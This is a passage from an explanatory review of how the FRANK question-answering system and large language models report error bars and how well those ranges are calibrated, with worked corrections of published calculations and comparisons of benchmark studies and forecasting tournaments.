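The printed percentages are too small by a factor of 100. Nuamah and Bundy give the decimals as 0.001002 and 0.001695, which are 0.10% and 0.17%. An error bar of 0.0010% would be about 640 people, but the first source's two records differ by 200,000.

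The variance step also contains a mistake. The formula for b<sub>N</sub> uses the sum of the squared distances from the mean, but Nuamah and Bundy equate this sum with the variance, which is the average of the squared distances. This divides the disagreement between the records by two for the first source and by four for the second. With the full sum, the bars are about 92,000 and 214,000 people instead of 65,000 and 108,000.

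The starting value b<sub>0</sub> should be in squared people, but Nuamah and Bundy set it to the mean, which is in people. The mismatch hardly matters here, because 64 million is tiny beside a sum of squares in the tens of billions. If the same records were written in millions, however, b<sub>0</sub> would be 64 and the sum of squares only 0.034. The first source's coefficient would then be 8.9%, and the error bar would be 60 times as wide, although a change of units shouldn't affect it.

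Even with these faults corrected, the bar would show how much individual records vary, like the standard deviation of the ram's nine weighings, not how uncertain their average is. FRANK's wider bar may still be safer, because websites often copy each other.

FRANK saves the updated coefficient as the source's prior for later questions, including those about properties it hasn't looked up in that source before. In the example, a source's assumed error falls from 100% to a fraction of 1% after two or four population records roughly agree. That is a large adjustment on little evidence, and a source with good census figures may have poor figures for energy use.

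### Passing the variance up the tree

When FRANK adds two values A and B, it adds their variances:

σ²<sub>A+B</sub> = σ²<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>B</sub>.

For example, suppose one country has 60 million people with a standard deviation of 0.6 million, and another has 10 million with a standard deviation of 0.2 million. The variances are 0.36 and 0.04, so the total of 70 million has a standard deviation of √0.40, or 0.63 million. Its coefficient of variation is 0.9%, lower than either country's (1% and 2%), because an overestimate for one country may partly cancel an underestimate for the other.

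Measurement scientists use a more general version of this rule. In the University of Reading's account of uncertainty analysis, a tree connects each source of error to the final result through a *sensitivity coefficient*, which is how much the result changes when that input changes slightly. If the errors are independent, the result's variance is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. In a sum, every coefficient is 1, so the variances simply add. The squared relative errors approximately add in a product, so multiplying a population known to 3% by an income per head known to 4% gives a total income known to about 5%.

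Predictions add uncertainty of their own. FRANK's 2018 version uses *Gaussian process regression*, which uses many curves that fit the records. The curves lie close together near the records and spread out beyond the last one, and their spread in the target year is the variance that the prediction adds. In the group's diagram for Algeria, the two records shown have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5, and the forecast for 2021 has 0.6. Nuamah and Bundy don't give the formula that combines the regression's variance with that of the records.

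They class other operations as exact, meaning they pass on the uncertainty of their inputs but add none. This is right for an average but questionable for a maximum. Suppose FRANK estimates two countries' populations at 50 million each, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 5 million. The larger of the two true populations will be 52.8 million on average, because whichever country is larger is more likely to have been underestimated. FRANK's answer of 50 million would be biased downwards, and its error bar wouldn't show this.

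### Forty test questions

Bundy and colleagues randomly generated 100 questions about World Bank indicators, used 60 to develop FRANK and tested it on the other 40. They compared it with Google Search and with Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers from curated data. Except on simple retrieval questions, they hid the stored answers from FRANK so that it had to work them out. They couldn't hide the answers from the other two systems, which gave those systems an advantage.

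| Type of question | Google Search | Wolfram\|Alpha | FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving one fact | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Combining several facts | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| One question inside another | – | 50% | 80% |
| Prediction | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 25% | 55% | 80% |

FRANK's largest lead is on predictions, which the other systems could rarely look up. Google's average of 25% counts the missing result as zero.

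An answer counted as a success if it was within one standard deviation of the truth. Bundy and colleagues don't explain what standard deviation they used for Google and Wolfram|Alpha. If they judged FRANK's answers by its own error bars, 80% of those bars contained the truth, compared with an expected 68%. On 40 questions, perfectly calibrated bars would have about a 7% chance of reaching at least 80%, so the result alone is only weak evidence that FRANK's bars were too wide.

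This criterion also rewards wide error bars, as does any test that simply prefers higher coverage. FRANK's forecast for Ghana in 2021, 30.0 million give or take 32.1 million, would count as a success if the true population were anywhere from zero to 62 million. If Google and Wolfram|Alpha gave only a number, they could not benefit in this way. The 80% therefore depends on both the quality of the estimates and the width of the bars.

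### Ghana with the recent years hidden

Nuamah and Bundy also tested FRANK on Ghana's population in 2014, which was 26,962,563 according to their source. They hid the 2014 figure, then the figures for the two, three and four years ending in 2014. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| Years hidden | Estimate | Error bar (either way) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26,962,104 | 0.0008%, or about 216 | 0.0017%, or 459 |
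| 2013–2014 | 26,956,515 | 0.0002%, or about 54 | 0.022%, or 6,048 |
| 2012–2014 | 26,957,935 | 18.53%, or about 5.0 million | 0.017%, or 4,628 |
| 2011–2014 | 27,057,470 | 47.12%, or about 12.7 million | 0.35%, or 94,907 |

The original gives the second error as 0.0022%, but its own population figures imply 0.022%.

The estimates are very good, though the task may have been easier than it looks, since annual population figures between censuses are usually themselves estimates that follow a smooth trend. The error bars are poor. The bar was much too narrow with two years hidden, when the actual error was about 112 times the bar, and much too wide with four years hidden, when the bar was about 134 times the error.

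The first two bars may contain the same factor-of-100 mistake as the UK example. If so, the first should be about 21,600 people, which is wide enough, and the second about 5,400, which is slightly too narrow. Correcting the mistake would remove the worst overconfidence but leave the two huge bars unchanged.

A continuous ranked probability score shows how much a huge error bar worsens an answer. With four years hidden, FRANK's estimate alone would score about 0.09 million, which is its error. With FRANK's error bar, the score is about 3.0 million, more than 30 times worse, so the estimate alone would have served a user better.

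The error bars probably widen suddenly because the spread of a Gaussian process tends to return to its starting level as the forecast moves away from the data. That level may have been about 100% here, since Nuamah and Bundy gave every source a prior of 1.0. The 107% bar on the Ghana forecast for 2021 fits this explanation, though the papers don't give the regression's settings.

### Why correlation isn't calibration

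Nuamah and Bundy conclude that FRANK's uncertainty is "well-calibrated" because its bars tend to be wider when its errors are larger, but bars can follow this pattern and still be the wrong size. Across the four Ghana rows, the correlation between the stated bar and the actual error is 0.92, even though the printed bars are far too narrow in one row and far too wide in two others. Multiplying or dividing all four bars by 100 would leave the correlation unchanged.

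With correlation, a user can still expect an answer with a 50% bar to be less reliable than one with a 10% bar, just as a good ranking score separates reliable names from doubtful ones. But the user can't tell from correlation how large the error might be.

The group's other evidence is a plot of stated error against actual error, which appears in both 2018 papers. Nuamah and Bundy describe a test set of 20 questions. Bundy and colleagues add a straight line and call it a "fair fit", but neither paper reports a correlation coefficient or a coverage figure for the plot.

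On the plot's axes, stated uncertainty runs from 10% to 70% and actual error from zero to 18%. If an estimate is 18% too low, a bar of about 22% reaches the true value, so every wider bar must have contained it. If a bar of 50% were a real standard deviation, errors above 50% would occur about a third of the time. Bars across most of the plotted range of stated uncertainty are therefore much too wide.

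With perfect Gaussian bars, the points should fill a wedge that widens to the right, because some errors are close to zero and others are two standard deviations or more. About a third of the points should lie above the line where the error equals the bar. Bundy and colleagues say that the points would ideally lie close to a straight line, but this would be a bad sign. A better test would count the points whose error exceeds the bar, separately for narrow and wide bars, because opposite faults in the two groups can cancel out in the overall coverage.

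### Gaussian beliefs and independent errors

FRANK assumes that every number has a Gaussian distribution, which keeps the calculation fast and simple. But with a prior of 100%, this assumption gives every population a 16% chance of being negative before FRANK has compared any records. The 2021 forecast for Ghana still has about a 17% chance of being negative. Nuamah and Bundy acknowledge a similar problem when a mean is close to zero or its sign is unknown.

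A Gaussian also describes typing mistakes badly. Suppose five records give a population of 64 million and a sixth, missing a digit, gives 6.4 million. The average is 54.4 million and the standard deviation is about 21 million. The error bar contains the right figure but is centred on a value that no source supports. A person would probably spot the missing digit and report 64 million, which is also the median of the six records.

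Nuamah and Bundy also assume that errors are independent, both between records and between branches of the tree. The sum rule depends on this. If two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is

σ²<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>B</sub> + 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>,

and FRANK leaves out the last term. This may not matter much for two countries, but it does for a continent. Suppose FRANK adds forecasts for 50 countries of equal size, each with a 10% error bar. If the errors are independent, the total has a bar of 1.4%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.2, the bar should be 4.6%, and if all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction by the same proportion, it should be 10%. Some correlation is likely, because FRANK uses the same regression method for every country and a war or pandemic can affect many of them at once.

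So FRANK's error bars can be too narrow for large sums even if they are too wide for single forecasts. Nuamah and Bundy planned to relax both assumptions in later work.

### Tracing a bar to its parts

Despite its faults, FRANK's method has an advantage over a language model that simply writes "give or take 2 million", because a user can inspect the parts that make up FRANK's error bar. In the two-country example, the larger country contributes 0.36 of the total variance of 0.40, or 90%. A user who needs a more precise answer should therefore look for better data on that country, since perfect data on the smaller one would narrow the bar only from 0.63 to 0.60 million.

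In 2020, Nuamah and Bundy added an interface in which users can click on any node of the tree and read an explanation. For France's population in 2026, FRANK reports that it couldn't find the figure, fitted a function to data from 2010 to 2018, and took its facts from the World Bank and Wikidata. Users can choose how much of the surrounding tree to include. The explanations don't state how much each step adds to the error bar, although each node has an uncertainty attribute from which FRANK could calculate this.

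The explanations also reveal mistakes that an error bar would not show. In Nuamah and Bundy's list of examples, one question asks for the 2025 population of the European country with the highest GDP in 2010. The listed answer is 8,176,000, but the explanation beside it gives the country as Germany and the predicted population as 85,632,039. Another question asks which Asian country consumed the most energy in 2012, but its explanation refers to 2010.

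FRANK's error bars cover only noise in the records and regression uncertainty. They don't cover the chance that FRANK misread the question, matched it to the wrong property or used the wrong year. Such mistakes can cause errors much larger than the bar, but users can look for them by tracing the calculation. Developers can also check the steps in the public version of the code, which is in the frank-lab-ai repository.

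### Later work at Edinburgh

The group has since moved towards combining FRANK's style of reasoning with neural networks. Nuamah (2021), in *Deep Algorithmic Question Answering*, proposed using neural networks as components of a step-by-step process that people can inspect. Nuamah and Bundy (2023), in *ALIST*, set out a more formal version of FRANK's attribute lists, which can record the uncertainty and data source of each value. They planned to use these lists to train models that split questions and combine the results, but gave no new method for calculating error bars.

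People have to write FRANK's splitting rules by hand, which is one reason to bring in language models. In *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on questions modelled on FRANK's. Human raters judged the approach rational in 83% to 95% of responses, depending on the model. The facts were less reliable. For example, one model attributed a population figure for Hawaii to the World Bank, which doesn't publish one.

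The same study lists "8.43 million" for Togo's population as inaccurate because the official figure is 8,442,580. The error is only 0.15%, about half that of the harmless rounding in "63 million" for the UK. An error bar would have shown whether the answer implied more precision than the model had.

In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026) gave models 22 tools, including tools for retrieving World Bank data and doing arithmetic. The model chose which tools to call, a program ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to do next. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, answered up to 86% of 400 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when it had to do the arithmetic without tools. The models didn't invent data values in this setting, though some invented the codes needed to retrieve them. All the models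 tested were small or older ones by late 2026, so current models would probably do better.

Ferguson and colleagues scored final answers for accuracy, without error bars. That makes sense for this test, because the reference answers came from the same tables as the models' data and are therefore exact. The researchers leave reasoning under uncertainty to future work.

None of these papers connects FRANK to a language model, but FRANK's treatment of variance would fit this design. Each retrieval tool could return a standard deviation with its value, and each arithmetic tool could apply the formula for its operation. The language model would plan the calculation without guessing the width of the error bar. Developers would still need a realistic starting error estimate for each source, which they could get by comparing the source's past figures with later corrections instead of assuming an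 error of 100%.

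## How language models produce error bars, and how often these contain the truth

A user can get an error bar from a language model by asking for one, without any of FRANK's arithmetic. Some models offer a range unprompted. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027. The model gave 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, but it didn't state a confidence level, so the error bar is incomplete.

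### Getting a range from a model

The usual way to get error bars from a language model is to include a confidence level in the question. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) told models to give a lower and an upper bound and to be, for example, 90% sure that the answer fell between them. The model writes these bounds as text, as it does when it states a percentage, and nothing in the process makes the width of the range match the size of its errors.

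A developer can also ask the model for each end of the range separately. For a 90% range, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles. A consistent model should give the same range either way.

Renda and colleagues mainly asked models for a named distribution and its parameters, from which a program can calculate a range at any level. This format is easy to get wrong. One parameter of a log-normal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a model that expects a median of $30 has to write 3.4. If it writes 30, it has reported a median of about $10 trillion. The instructions describe this mistake and tell the model to convert its parameters back as a check.

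A developer can get a range without asking the model how uncertain it is, by asking the same question repeatedly. For example, the developer might collect 100 answers, drop the five lowest and five highest, and report the span of the other 90. If the model recalls the same wrong figure every time, the range shrinks to that figure.

The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, also affects the span. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose trying several temperatures on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the best ranges. They didn't run this procedure, because it needs many samples.

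They did test a method that takes less compute and uses token probabilities. GPT-4o-mini answered order-of-magnitude questions with one whole number, the power of ten, and a program read the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens. The program rescaled the probabilities of the whole numbers to add up to 100%, then added numbers to the range, most probable first, until their total probability exceeded the confidence level. Suppose the model gives 60% to 13, 20% to 12, 12% to 14, 5% to 11 and 3% to 15. The three most probable numbers add up to 92%, so the 90% range is 12 to 14. The 95% range also includes 11, and the 99% range includes all five numbers.

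These ranges contained the truth far more often than the ranges GPT-4o-mini wrote when asked. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level, from 59% to 89% at the 95% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. The token probabilities therefore captured uncertainty that was missing from the written ranges. At the 90% level, however, the average Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so these ranges were not better overall despite their higher coverage.

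Epstein and colleagues tested models from three companies, but only OpenAI gave access to enough token probabilities for this method. The method also suits powers of ten better than most numbers, because an exponent such as "13" is usually a single token. A population such as 63,182,000 takes several tokens, and the first one doesn't show how many digits will follow.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

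Four studies measured how often ranges that models wrote on request contained the true value. Bahaj and colleagues used 6,926 questions about company finances, medicine and general knowledge. Epstein and colleagues used 500 test questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 400 population statistics, such as the share of a country's men who have diabetes. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 1,000 questions with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, and let the models search a fixed collection of earlier news articles.

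| Study | Models | Level asked for | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 6% to 80%, depending on model, subject and prompt |
| Epstein and colleagues | Three small commercial models | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 11, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 62% to 79% |

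No model's ranges contained the truth as often as requested, and the shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. On 1,000 independent questions, well-calibrated 90% ranges would nearly always contain the truth between 88% and 92% of the time.

If we assume that errors follow a Gaussian curve centred on the model's estimate, we can calculate from coverage how much wider the ranges should have been. On that assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 79% coverage in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, needed ranges about 1.3 times as wide. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% in Hobor and colleagues' test, needed ranges about 3.5 times as wide, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with 9.5%, needed ranges about 16 times as wide.

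The older models barely adjusted their ranges to the requested confidence level. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 67% of the time when Bahaj and colleagues asked for 95%, and 69% of the time when they asked for 60%. So it was overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 60%. Epstein and colleagues also found that their models' ranges contained the truth about equally often at requested levels from 90% to 99.8%.

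Bahaj and colleagues report almost no correlation between the confidence level and the width of the range, but their finding that coverage stays flat across levels is more convincing. A Gaussian range should be 2.3 times as wide at 95% as at 60%. However, the true answers in their study run from about minus 2 billion to nearly 10 trillion, and such differences between questions could hide a correct widening on each one.

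Some of the flatness may come from the questions, many of which have exact numbers as answers. For example, one question is how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine doctors recommend, and the answer is 3. A model that has learned this answer will include 3 in a range of any width, but a model that has learned a different schedule may miss it at every confidence level.

Newer models widen their ranges at higher confidence levels, but not by enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, and coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. Not specifying a level lowered coverage from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

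Most models in this test had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% when it was above 100,000. Coverage also fell when models chose to search for more rounds, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko reasonably attribute this to harder questions, since a model keeps searching when it hasn't found what it needs.

They also conclude that models widen their ranges on questions where their estimates are worse. Their evidence is a plot of width against error, but they divide both by the true value, and that division alone can create a correlation. Suppose a model forecasts 100, give or take 20, on two questions, and the true values are 100 and 50. The relative widths are 40% and 80%, and the relative errors are zero and 100%. The plot would show a wider range for the worse estimate, although the model gave the same range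 both times.

Some of the questions don't require a forecast. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, but they had already agreed on $300 billion in November 2024. If many questions are like this, coverage on real forecasts is lower than the figures in the table.

### Sampling error or the model's own doubt

Hobor and colleagues found much lower coverage than Qin and Andriushchenko, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the truth 43% of the time in Hobor and colleagues' test, and its 90% intervals contained it 65% to 73% of the time in Qin and Andriushchenko's. The wording of the request may explain part of the difference.

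In a typical question from Hobor and colleagues' test, a model must estimate what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and give "a 95% confidence interval". Statisticians report confidence intervals with survey percentages to show sampling error, the error that comes from questioning only some of the population. A model might guess 40%, assume a survey of 1,000 people, and give a range of 37% to 43%. That range correctly reflects the sampling error of such a survey, but it leaves out the model's uncertainty about the 40% guess itself, which could easily justify a range of 20% to 65%.

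The forecasting questions mostly avoid this confusion. No survey has measured next year's silver shortage, so a "90% prediction interval" for it can hardly mean sampling error.

Renda and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. They drew 178 statistics from a US health survey, a job-listings database and a database of company funding. Many of the statistics combine several randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression, so probably few of them appear in print. The researchers explicitly told the models to report uncertainty about the population figure and to exclude variation between individuals.

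Renda and colleagues found that, for the best models, more than 80% of the true figures on both health and jobs fell within two standard deviations of the models' estimates. That range is about as wide as a 95% range. Hobor and colleagues never found coverage above 44% for 95% ranges, although they used the same health survey, data from the same jobs website, and newer models. Renda and colleagues also found that models were overconfident on health and company funding but underconfident on jobs.

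The two tests used different questions, so comparing them can't settle the matter. A developer could resolve this by giving one model the same 400 questions twice, first with Hobor and colleagues' wording and then with a request for "a range that you are 95% sure contains the true figure, allowing for everything you don't know". If coverage rose to 70% or 80%, the original figures would mostly reflect a misunderstanding.

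Wording probably doesn't explain everything. Bahaj and colleagues used plain language of this kind, and their models still had low coverage. Hobor and colleagues' models also made large errors on health. Their median estimate for percentages in the health survey was 18.0%, whereas the true median was 40.3%. A range would have to be very wide to cover errors of that size. The question about Germany is also vague, because it doesn't define "extremely high". A wider range or a request for a definition would have been appropriate, and many of the replies that Hobor and colleagues couldn't use were requests for clarification or refusals to estimate.

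### More reasoning and web search

Hobor and colleagues ran most of their models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers. The models gave wider ranges with more effort, but coverage across the models didn't change significantly. Accuracy didn't improve consistently either. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

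Missing answers complicate these comparisons. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its 2,000-token allowance on reasoning and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, compared with about 25% when it had more tokens and answered most or all of the questions. The questions it answered at low effort were probably the easy ones.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage on Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasts from 65% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, and GPT-5.1 lost one. Extra reasoning can help, but even the largest gain closed less than a third of the gap to 90%.

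Web search also had mixed effects. In a trial with 25 questions from each of their four sources, Hobor and colleagues found that search made estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but with so few questions this could be due to chance. On the news forecasts, search raised coverage, especially for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2.

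The kind of question may explain this difference. News articles often report recent values of the quantity being forecast. Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data, so a search is more likely to find a similar figure for a different group, which could make a good estimate less accurate.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for a quantity but bases each answer on a randomly placed slice of it, treating the slice as the whole distribution. They call this a *perception tunnel*. Every slice contains the same share of the probability, written β.

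A range at a given level then contains that share of the slice, so if the full belief is well calibrated,

coverage = β × level.

With β at 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. So the hypothesis explains why coverage stays near 65% as the level rises towards 100%.

The formula also predicts much lower coverage at low levels, but Bahaj and colleagues didn't find this for the same model. Coverage of 67% at the 95% level implies a β of about 0.71, which predicts 42% coverage at the 60% level, whereas they observed 69%. The many exact answers in their results weaken this objection, since the theory assumes a smooth belief about a quantity. Asking for 50% ranges on estimated quantities would be a fairer test.

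Asking a model the same question repeatedly would also test this hypothesis. If the slices move around, the model's ranges should change from one reply to the next. With β at 0.65, the lower end of a 90% range would fall anywhere between the 3% and 38% quantiles of the full belief. The correct lower end, the 5% quantile, is one twentieth of the way up that interval, and Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β. A developer could therefore ask 100 times and take roughly the fifth-lowest lower end and the fifth-highest upper end, which should give a range with about 90% coverage. If the model gave nearly the same narrow range every time, the method would fail and the hypothesis would be wrong.

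They didn't run this test, but Bahaj and colleagues ran a similar one. For each question, they merged three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges, keeping the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. Under the tunnel hypothesis, three randomly placed slices should spread over half of the available room on average, so merging should add (1 − β)/2 to the coverage. The table compares this prediction with the results at the 95% level.

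| Subject | One range | Three merged, predicted | Three merged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medicine | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Merging the ranges helped, but less than the hypothesis predicts, and the shortfall is largest on finance. The ranges overlapped too much, perhaps because the model's whole belief was often wrong, not just its view of that belief, and asking the model again can't correct a wrong belief.

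Other ways of combining the replies didn't work as well. Averaging the three lower ends and the three upper ends left coverage about the same or slightly lower. When Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini its earlier ranges and asked for a better one, coverage fell by 3 to 9 points, depending on the subject.

### Conformal adjustment

A developer who has enough questions with known answers can correct narrow ranges without knowing why they are narrow. *Conformal adjustment* widens them by an amount learned from past errors so that they reach the stated coverage. Hobor and colleagues' version divides each past error by the width of the stated range. If the model estimated ŷ<sub>i</sub> with a range from l<sub>i</sub> to u<sub>i</sub>, and the truth was y<sub>i</sub>, the ratio is

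s<sub>i</sub> = |y<sub>i</sub> − ŷ<sub>i</sub>| / (u<sub>i</sub> − l<sub>i</sub>).

The developer sorts the ratios for n past questions from smallest to largest. For coverage of 1 − α, the multiplier q is the ratio in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. The adjusted range for a new question is

ŷ ± q × (u − l).

Suppose the multiplier is 1.8 and a model estimates a population at 63 million, with a range of 62 to 64 million. That range is 2 million wide, so the adjusted error bar extends 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 million either way, from 59.4 to 66.6 million.

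The multiplier applies to the range's full width on each side of the estimate. With a multiplier of 3, a range of 35% to 45% around an estimate of 40% would become 10% to 70%, which is six times as wide. A multiplier of 0.5 would leave the range unchanged, and 1.8 would make it 3.6 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues found multipliers of 2 to 5 and describe them as expanding the ranges two to five times, but by their own formula the expansion is four to ten times.

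The guarantee depends on all the questions, old and new, coming from the same source in random order. The new question's ratio is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 ratios, so the chance that it is no larger than the ratio in position k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument doesn't require Gaussian errors or a sensible model. After the adjustment, coverage in Hobor and colleagues' test came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject.

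They recommend at least 15 past questions for each combination, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With 15, even the largest ratio guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%. In their own test, each combination had at most 30 past questions, and with 30 the formula gives the largest ratio, so one unusually bad answer could set the width of every range for that combination.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. If three quarters of the questions are easy and their ranges always contain the truth, coverage on the rest can be as low as 80% while the average is still 95%. A user who asks mostly hard questions would then get ranges that contain the truth less often than the stated level. The guarantee also stops holding when the kind of question changes. A multiplier learned from questions about populations may be wrong for questions about salaries, and the multiplier has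 to be learned again for each new version of the model.

Multiplying the width can give absurd results. If a model estimates a disease rate at 3%, with a range of 1% to 8%, a multiplier of 2 gives 3% plus or minus 14 points, which extends well below zero. If the stated range is a single point, no multiplier can widen it.

Epstein and colleagues avoid the second problem by extending both ends of each range by a fixed amount. To set this amount, they measure how far each past answer lay outside its range and take the value in position k. This is practical because all their answers are powers of ten. The adjustment brought coverage close to the stated levels and lowered the average Winkler score at the 99% level from 293 to 119.

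But every range widens by the same amount, regardless of the model's confidence. With 500 past questions and a 99% level, position k is 496, so the fifth-largest miss sets the amount added to every range, even for the easiest questions.

### People's intervals depend on the question

People, like the models, give intervals that are too narrow. Their 90% intervals typically contain the truth only 40% to 60% of the time, and in one experiment their 75% and 99% intervals had almost the same width. People are better calibrated when they choose between two answers and state their confidence in the choice. That confidence tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), whereas their intervals are almost never too wide.

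The way a question is asked can change how often intervals contain the truth, even when the underlying belief should be the same. When psychologists asked people directly for 80% intervals, the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time. When they asked for one value with a 90% chance of being below the truth and another with a 90% chance of being above it, the intervals contained the truth 57% of the time. In another experiment, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that about six were right.

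These people apparently didn't believe their own intervals. One explanation is that everyday ranges have to be informative as well as accurate. A builder who says a job will take two or three weeks gives the customer a useful guess. "Between four days and five months" would be more likely to be right, but the customer couldn't plan around it. People may bring this habit of giving narrow, informative ranges to experiments and pay little attention to the percentage in the instructions.

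Language models learn from text full of such ranges, so they could have picked up the same habit. When Qin and Andriushchenko didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave ranges that contained the truth about two thirds of the time. That may be roughly the default level for these models. Asking for 90% ranges raised the share that contained the truth, but not all the way to 90%.

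Changing the format helps people, but there is less evidence that it helps models. Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the parameters of a distribution, for five quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, and found no consequential difference in accuracy or calibration. However, the models gave all five quantiles in one reply, so they could still have treated them as a single range. Asking for each end of the range in a separate conversation would match the human experiment more closely.

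In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval questions, models estimated the probability that a range of fixed width contained the true answer, instead of writing the range themselves. The models showed the hard-easy effect, as people do when they choose between answers. But LifeEval used different questions and mostly different models, so the comparison with written ranges is indirect.

A developer could test whether a model gives its own 90% ranges a 90% chance of being right by presenting each range in a new conversation, as the user's suggestion, and asking how likely it is to contain the truth. If the model typically answered 60%, the overconfidence would come from asking for a range, and the developer could use these probabilities to correct the widths. If it typically answered 90%, the model would be overconfident whether asked for a range or a probability.

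### Forecasting tournaments

Systems built from language models now forecast quantities about as well as experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For numeric questions, forecasters submit a probability distribution, and Metaculus averages the distributions of the ten best bots to get a team forecast.

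In spring 2026, the bot team outscored the professionals by 3.5 points per question on 21 numeric questions. It trailed them by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 points on nine multiple-choice questions. A year earlier, it had trailed by 23 points on numeric questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, so the bots' lead on numeric questions could be luck, but the improvement over the year is large.

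The summer 2026 tournament was even closer overall. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question across all question types, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

These results are compatible with the poor coverage of the ranges that single models write. A tournament score compares the two teams, so a close result doesn't show that either team's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Professionals may also be overconfident about numbers.

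The bots also do much more than ask one model for a range. According to its makers, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research tools in parallel, builds a detailed distribution for each numeric question and combines several runs. When forecasts disagree, averaging their distributions produces a wider one. If two forecasts have means of 60 and 66, each with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Averaging two overconfident forecasts can therefore produce a sensible error bar, provided that their errors differ.

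Averaging helps only if the individual forecasts are good enough. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question lower than the professionals.

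## Answers that need both reports, or turn one into the other

FRANK sometimes answers a question about numbers with a name. To answer "Which country will have the largest population in Africa in 2021?", it estimates each country's population and returns the country with the highest estimate. The answer is discrete, but its uncertainty comes from the population estimates.

### A name worked out from numbers

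Bundy and colleagues propose attaching the winner's coefficient of variation to its name. In their diagram for this question, the coefficient at the top of the tree is 0.7. If FRANK answered "Nigeria, 0.7", many users would read that as a 70% chance that the answer is right, although a higher coefficient means more doubt. Even a user who understood the coefficient would learn only how far off the estimate of Nigeria's population might be. Users need the probability that Nigeria is ahead of every other country to judge the answer.

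Suppose the two leading estimates are 50 million and 47 million, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 million and independent errors. The estimated lead is 3 million. Variances add even for a difference, so the lead has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16), or 5 million. A lead of zero is 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and 73% of a Gaussian lies above that point. The answer should therefore be "the first country, 73%".

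The winner's coefficient of variation is 3/50, or 6%, whatever the other country's population. The table changes only the rival's estimate.

| Rival's estimate (millions) | Lead (millions) | Probability that the first country is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9 ± 4 | 0.1 ± 5 | 51% |
| 47 ± 4 | 3 ± 5 | 73% |
| 40 ± 4 | 10 ± 5 | 98% |

Shared errors make the sum of two estimates less certain but a comparison between them more certain, because the errors partly cancel in the difference. If the errors in the 50 and 47 million estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the lead's standard deviation falls to 3.6 million and the probability that the first quantity is larger rises to 80%.

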